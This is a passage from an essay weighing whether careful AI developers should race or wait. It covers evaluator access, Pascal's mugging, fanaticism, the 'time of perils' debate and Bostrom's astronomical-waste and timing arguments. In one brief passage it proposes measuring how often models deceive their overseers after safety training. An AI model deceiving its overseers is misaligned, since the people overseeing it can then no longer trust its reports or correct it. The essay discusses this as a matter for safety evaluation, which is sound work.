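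| Give way to a safer rival | Agreed criteria, then a transfer of staff and computers | OpenAI promised this in 2018 |

Evaluators are the most promising item, because they could check several of the others. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside some banks. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill for access may also hesitate to embarrass it. A law guaranteeing their access would remove that pressure.

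Anthropic's promise to stop if it decides that nobody can build AI safely is the most important commitment and the vaguest. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes safe AI is possible now, or why he would notice if it weren't. Amodei could answer part of this by stating in advance which results would change his mind, and letting people with no shares in the company judge whether they had occurred. For example, he could set a limit on how often models deceive their overseers after safety training, and a date by which Anthropic must meet it.

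OpenAI's old promise to help a safer rival is the most direct reply to Yudkowsky's complaint about people with bright ideas. A developer who wants a careful project to win, and not simply to win, should be willing for the careful project to be somebody else's. Such a merger could be worth a great deal. In the base example, a project with a 20% chance of winning raises the chance of a good outcome from 20% to 22%. If it joined forces with an equally careful rival and their combined chance of winning were 40%, the figure would be

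0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.29

OpenAI and Anthropic are the two leading claimants to the role of careful developer. In November 2023, after dismissing Sam Altman, OpenAI's board approached Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about merging the two companies. Amodei declined, and Altman was back in charge of OpenAI within days.

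## Small probabilities and enormous stakes

In the base example, raising the value of a good future from 1 to a million did not change whether the careful project should join the race. The size of the future matters more when the project competes for money with something modest and reliable, such as malaria nets. Bostrom has estimated that the future could hold 10⁵² human lives, most of them running as software. With that many lives at stake, almost any chance of saving the future seems worth funding.

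### Three quadrillion dollars

A satirist on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as possible with limited money, followed this reasoning to its end. The proposal was to rush a friendly AI into existence before tiny self-copying robots could kill everyone. Suppose that the chance of success is even one in 10⁴⁰:

10⁻⁴⁰ × 10⁵² = 10¹² lives

That is a trillion lives, over a hundred times the present population. The satirist took $3,000 as GiveWell's estimate of what it costs to save a life, and concluded that humanity should be willing to spend $3 quadrillion, or about 25 years of the world's economic output.

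The satirist then asked for $1 million a year, for ten or at most twenty years, citing a one in 10⁴⁸ chance of personally building the AI. On those odds, $20 million would save an expected 10,000 lives at $2,000 each, a lower cost per life than the charities offer.

The multiplication is correct. The mistake is using "even" to present one in 10⁴⁰ as a concession to sceptics, when it is a precise claim for which nobody has any evidence. Nobody can tell a chance of one in 10⁴⁰ from one in 10⁶⁰, and at one in 10⁶⁰ the expected benefit would be a hundred-millionth of a life, worth about three thousandths of a cent.

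The calculation also leaves out the chance that the money does harm, since a rushed AI might itself cause extinction. If that chance were 1.1 in 10⁴⁰, slightly higher than the chance of success, the plan would result in an expected net loss of a hundred billion lives.

### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky (2007) named this kind of trap in *Pascal's Mugging*, and Bostrom (2009) turned it into a short dialogue with the same title. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet, promising to return the next day with many times its contents. Pascal refuses. He thinks there may be a one in 1,000 chance that the man would bring back ten times the money, but a much lower chance that he would bring back 2,000 times as much. Pascal reasons well so far, because he trusts the mugger less as the promises grow.

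The mugger then claims magic powers and offers extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that he has the powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. Only then does the mugger name his price. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion of them:

1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion − 1 = 99 happy days

In "Pascal's Mugging", Pascal finds no flaw in the mugger's mathematics and hands over his wallet. He should have kept lowering his trust in the mugger as the offer rose, as he did when the mugger was offering money.

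That advice is hard to turn into a general rule. Yudkowsky's original worry was about a mind that prefers simple hypotheses, as Occam's razor recommends, and measures their simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could state them. A slightly longer program can describe an enormously larger number. In a notation that uses arrows for repeated powers, 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each one the exponent of the three below it. An extra arrow makes a hypothesis only a little less simple but can raise the stakes enormously. An AI that maximised expected value in this way might neglect people's ordinary needs to pursue wild possibilities, so the problem affects the design of a friendly AI as well as the case for funding one.

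In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the philosopher Dylan Balfour describes a mugger who claims no magical powers. The mugger shows Pascal published estimates that the Earth will stay habitable for about a billion years. With an average population of a billion, that allows for around ten quadrillion future people. If giving up the wallet had a one in a quadrillion chance of preventing extinction, it would save ten lives in expectation. This mugger is harder to dismiss because his estimate of the number of future people is reasonable, and only the probability is made up.

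Anyone who accepts all such offers is committed to fanaticism, the rule that a tiny chance of a vast good is better than any certain modest good. Under this rule, the difference between careful and careless developers matters little. Suppose that a careful project has a 10% chance of securing 10⁵² good lives. A crank with no safety plan says that undiscovered physics will let his AI create 10¹⁰⁰ good lives, and he has a one in 10⁴⁰ chance of being right and succeeding. The careful project's expected value is 10⁵¹ lives and the crank's is 10⁶⁰, a billion times as many. The careful project can win the argument only by promising more lives, and people who want to ban AI can use the same tactic.

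Rejecting fanaticism has drawbacks too. One way to reject it is to put a ceiling on value. Suppose that *n* good lives are worth 1 − 1/*n*², so that no number of lives is worth more than 1. Ten good lives are then worth 0.99, while a 90% chance of a trillion good lives, with a 10% chance of none, is worth only 0.90. Under this formula, a guarantee of ten good lives is better than the gamble. A formula that approaches its ceiling more slowly avoids this example but has the same problem with larger numbers.

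Another way is to ignore very small chances. The Marquis de Condorcet put the limit at around one in 100,000 and the mathematician Émile Borel at one in a million. But a volunteer in an American presidential campaign may have only a one in ten million chance of changing the result, and few people would call all such volunteers irrational. The philosopher Nick Beckstead argued that anyone who avoids both fanaticism and excessive timidity must rank some prospects in a circle, each better than the next and the last better than the first. No known rule for these cases is satisfactory, which is a good reason not to base a decision about AI on one.

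### The war that never came

The satirist's robots come from a real episode, in which the probabilities were not small at all. In March 1999 Yudkowsky, then 19, told the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology, that humanity had at most a 30% chance of survival. He expected a war fought with nanotechnology. A member called den Otter quoted his dates in a reply:

| Event | Earliest | Most realistic |
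|---|---|---|
| War with nanotechnology | 2003 | Before 2015 |
| An AI that can improve itself | 2006 | 2020 |
| A human who becomes superintelligent | 2025 | 2040 |

If the realistic dates were right, the war would come at least five years before the AI, so only an unusually fast project could save anyone. This was why Yudkowsky was not "picky" about what kind of superintelligence came first. He was far from certain that an AI would be less friendly than a superintelligent human.

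Den Otter replied that Yudkowsky overestimated the danger of nanotechnology and underestimated that of superintelligence. He considered nanotechnology a fairly dumb technology in the hands of fairly dumb people, whereas a superintelligence would be like a god among monkeys. His own plan was to escape to Mars and delay everyone else's superintelligence until he could become superintelligent himself. This was no more practical than Yudkowsky's plan, but Yudkowsky later largely agreed that superintelligence was the greater danger.

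The estimates had very little basis. In another message, Yudkowsky asked why, if there was obviously a 1% chance of the Earth's destruction, there should not be a 10%, 70% or 95% chance. He was right that nothing protects people from their own mistakes, but that is no reason to prefer 70% to 1%. By October, a list member summarising his argument was calling the war "virtually certain", in a message that Yudkowsky answered. The promise of a friendly AI had no better basis. In 2000 the Singularity Institute guessed that its AI would surpass humans in about 2008 or 2010, and said it would not exist if it did not believe that its design would be friendly. Yudkowsky later gave up his early belief that superintelligence would be benevolent.

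Humanity's survival does not by itself refute the forecast, because survival is only about three times as likely if its true chance was 99% as if it was 30%. Better evidence against the forecast is that nobody built the weapons, so there was no narrow escape.

Suppose an AI built in a hurry had a 40% chance of turning out well. If waiting left humanity with a 30% chance of surviving nanotechnology, hurrying was better by ten points. If the danger from nanotechnology was really 5%, waiting was better by 55 points, and safety research could have continued in the meantime. If Yudkowsky overestimated the danger by even slightly more than ten points, haste was the wrong choice. A confident guess about an ordinary probability was enough to make building almost any AI look prudent, without any tiny probabilities or vast future in the calculation.

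### Ordinary probabilities

Most people who worry about AI deny that their argument relies on tiny chances. At a conference of effective altruists in 2015, people told the journalist Dylan Matthews that reducing the risk from AI was enormously important however small the chance of success. He objected that nobody could tell a chance of 10⁻¹⁵ from one of 10⁻⁵⁰. A defender of the research replied that Matthews had given no reason to think the chance was nearly that small. Someone who is merely unsure whether safety research will work should start with an estimate closer to 50%.

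*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* gives a more everyday version of this reply. People who fear AI cite chances such as 10%, 20% or 50%, which are the sort everyone deals with daily. If your library gives away ice cream one day a week and you can't remember which, it is sensible to drop in and check on a one-in-seven chance.

Yudkowsky, too, has rejected Pascalian arguments about existential risk. He reasoned that if a project has only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, some other project should have a better chance and should get the money instead. This is a good answer to the satirist's appeal, even for a fanatic who would act on tiny probabilities when the stakes are enormous.

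These replies deal with the charge of mugging, but 10% is the chance of a catastrophe, not the chance that a particular project prevents it. In the base example, joining gains two percentage points largely because the careful project has a one in five chance of winning. If that chance were one in a million and the project had no effect on its rivals, the gain would be 0.3 in a million.

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have suggested, as a lower bound, a one in 100,000 chance that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would avert an existential catastrophe from AI. Suppose that the catastrophe would kill everyone, and count only the eight billion people now alive:

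8 billion ÷ 100,000 = 80,000 lives

This comes to $12,500 a life, about four times what the best charities spend to save one. If the chance were one in 10,000, the cost would be $1,250, well under half what those charities spend. A person can therefore take the risk seriously without mentioning 10⁵² lives. The one-in-100,000 estimate is still a guess, as Yudkowsky's 70% was, but people can argue about it with evidence from existing AIs and safety research, whereas in 1999 there were no nanotechnological weapons to study.

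### The time of perils

The reply to Matthews goes too far in treating uncertainty as a reason to start near 50%. Many incompatible stories can be told about the distant future, and they cannot all have a 50% chance of being true. The philosopher David Thorstad has based much of his criticism of such calculations on this point.

One mistake Thorstad discusses in the podcast interview *David Thorstad: Evidence, Uncertainty, and Existential Risk* is confusing the risk in one period with the risk over all time. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, it can expect to survive four more centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk would take an immense effort but raise the average only to five, because later centuries would be as dangerous as before.

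The gain is much bigger if humanity is living through a "time of perils", a dangerous stretch after which it will be safe for a very long time. Suppose that the risk after this century falls to one in a million per century. Removing this century's risk is then worth about

0.20 × 1,000,000 = 200,000 centuries

One of the main reasons people give for expecting such safety is that a friendly AI, something like Yudkowsky's Sysop, could prevent later disasters. Thorstad finds this very hard to believe, because the risk would have to be startlingly high now, fall by a factor of at least 10,000 within a few centuries, and then stay low without exception for perhaps a million years or more.

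The philosopher Richard Chappell objects that showing the hypothesis is probably false is not enough. If it has a 1% chance of being true, removing this century's risk is worth about 2,000 centuries on average instead of one. To bring the value back down to about one century, a critic must show that the chance is no more than about one in 200,000.

In December 2025, Thorstad gave the name "nontrivial probability gambit" to the reply that a future with enormous stakes surely deserves a probability of 1%. Anyone can describe such a future and say the same about it. His example was the "time of Carol", in which a dictator named Carol tortures all living beings for a very long time. A defender who meets every objection with another 1% also divides the expected value by 100 each time. Three of them multiply to one in a million, which reduces 200,000 centuries to a fifth of a century.

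Chappell objected that Thorstad had misread him. He had wanted to show that an unlikely model can dominate an average, not to establish the 1% figure, and he considers the time of perils far more credible than the futures Thorstad made up. Another participant gave a good reason to agree, which is that most people want humanity to survive and may work towards a safe future, while hardly anyone wants Thorstad's futures.

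Chappell has the stronger argument about averages, but it does little to support the build-first argument. The time of Carol is not especially far-fetched, since it is the permanent tyranny that a malevolent ruler with an obedient AI might establish. A careful project has some chance of making that tyranny possible, or of producing a near miss. When a project could bring about either an enormous good or an enormous evil, a larger future magnifies both, so the decision still depends on how likely each is and how bad the evil would be compared with the good.

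### Ten million years of patience

A vast future can also be a reason to wait. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with what looks like the strongest possible case for haste. Stars are already burning, and their energy is going to waste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars, and Bostrom supposed that each could support ten billion people. For every second that humanity delays settling them, more than ten trillion people who might have lived never will. If the people were software, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

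Bostrom nevertheless concluded that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety far ahead of speed, because a delay loses only a small part of the future that extinction would eliminate. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one percent of a billion years is ten million, so lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

By the same reasoning, a ten-year pause in AI development costs about a hundred-millionth of the future, and is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than that. Anthropic's six-week delay would need to lower it by only about one in nine billion. (This assumes that a civilisation of AIs would not be nearly as good as a human one.)

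The serious risk in waiting is that something else might go wrong in the meantime. If other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, a ten-year pause lowers humanity's chance of survival by about one percentage point, an expected loss a million times as large as that from the starlight wasted during the pause. A pause by one developer may also let a careless rival finish first. Bostrom's 2002 argument for building superintelligence early relied on other dangers, as Yudkowsky's had in 1999, so it is consistent with Bostrom's 2003 argument for patience. But people who want to hurry for this reason have to show that the other dangers are large, and the size of the future doesn't show that.

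### People alive now

Waiting is less attractive to people who will die before they benefit from it. Bostrom noted in 2003 that anyone who counts only the interests of existing people must weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that those people die of old age first. His 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence examines the question from that perspective. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year pause, equal to roughly one in thirteen of those now alive. If a superintelligence could have saved them all, the pause would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by nearly eight percentage points, rather than by a hundred-millionth, to be worthwhile for existing people.

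Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, under a headline saying that superintelligence could save lives, "so we should go for it". Bostrom himself was more guarded in a comment on the paper, writing that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct stance, or the one he would endorse all things considered. He also warned that he might never get to the long-term analysis he had put off.

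Advocates of building first cannot combine the stakes of one of these views with the urgency of the other. A delay of decades matters little if the project is important because of 10⁵² future lives. The 170,000 deaths a day could make it urgent, but on that view the benefit is longer and better lives for eight billion people. Somebody may care about both groups, but future lives far outnumber present ones in a simple sum of expected lives, so anyone who gives the living much weight is not relying on the sum alone.

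Bostrom points out that even among the living, people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch than those who are young, healthy and comfortable. He adds that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. When he includes such caution in his model, the optimal wait is generally longer.

His advice to hurry first and pause before deployment depends on his expectation that safety will improve fastest in the weeks and months after researchers have the finished system, because they can then probe it directly and use its help. This plan would be dangerous for companies in a race, because the leader would have to stop just when it had the most to gain by continuing. If it did not stop, hurrying would have brought the danger forward without improving safety.

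Better medicine would lower the risk of dying while waiting for a safer superintelligence. Bostrom estimates that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, they could wait fifty years at less risk than ten years of waiting carries today. He does not estimate how likely such treatments are, but he thinks AI well short of superintelligence might help produce them.
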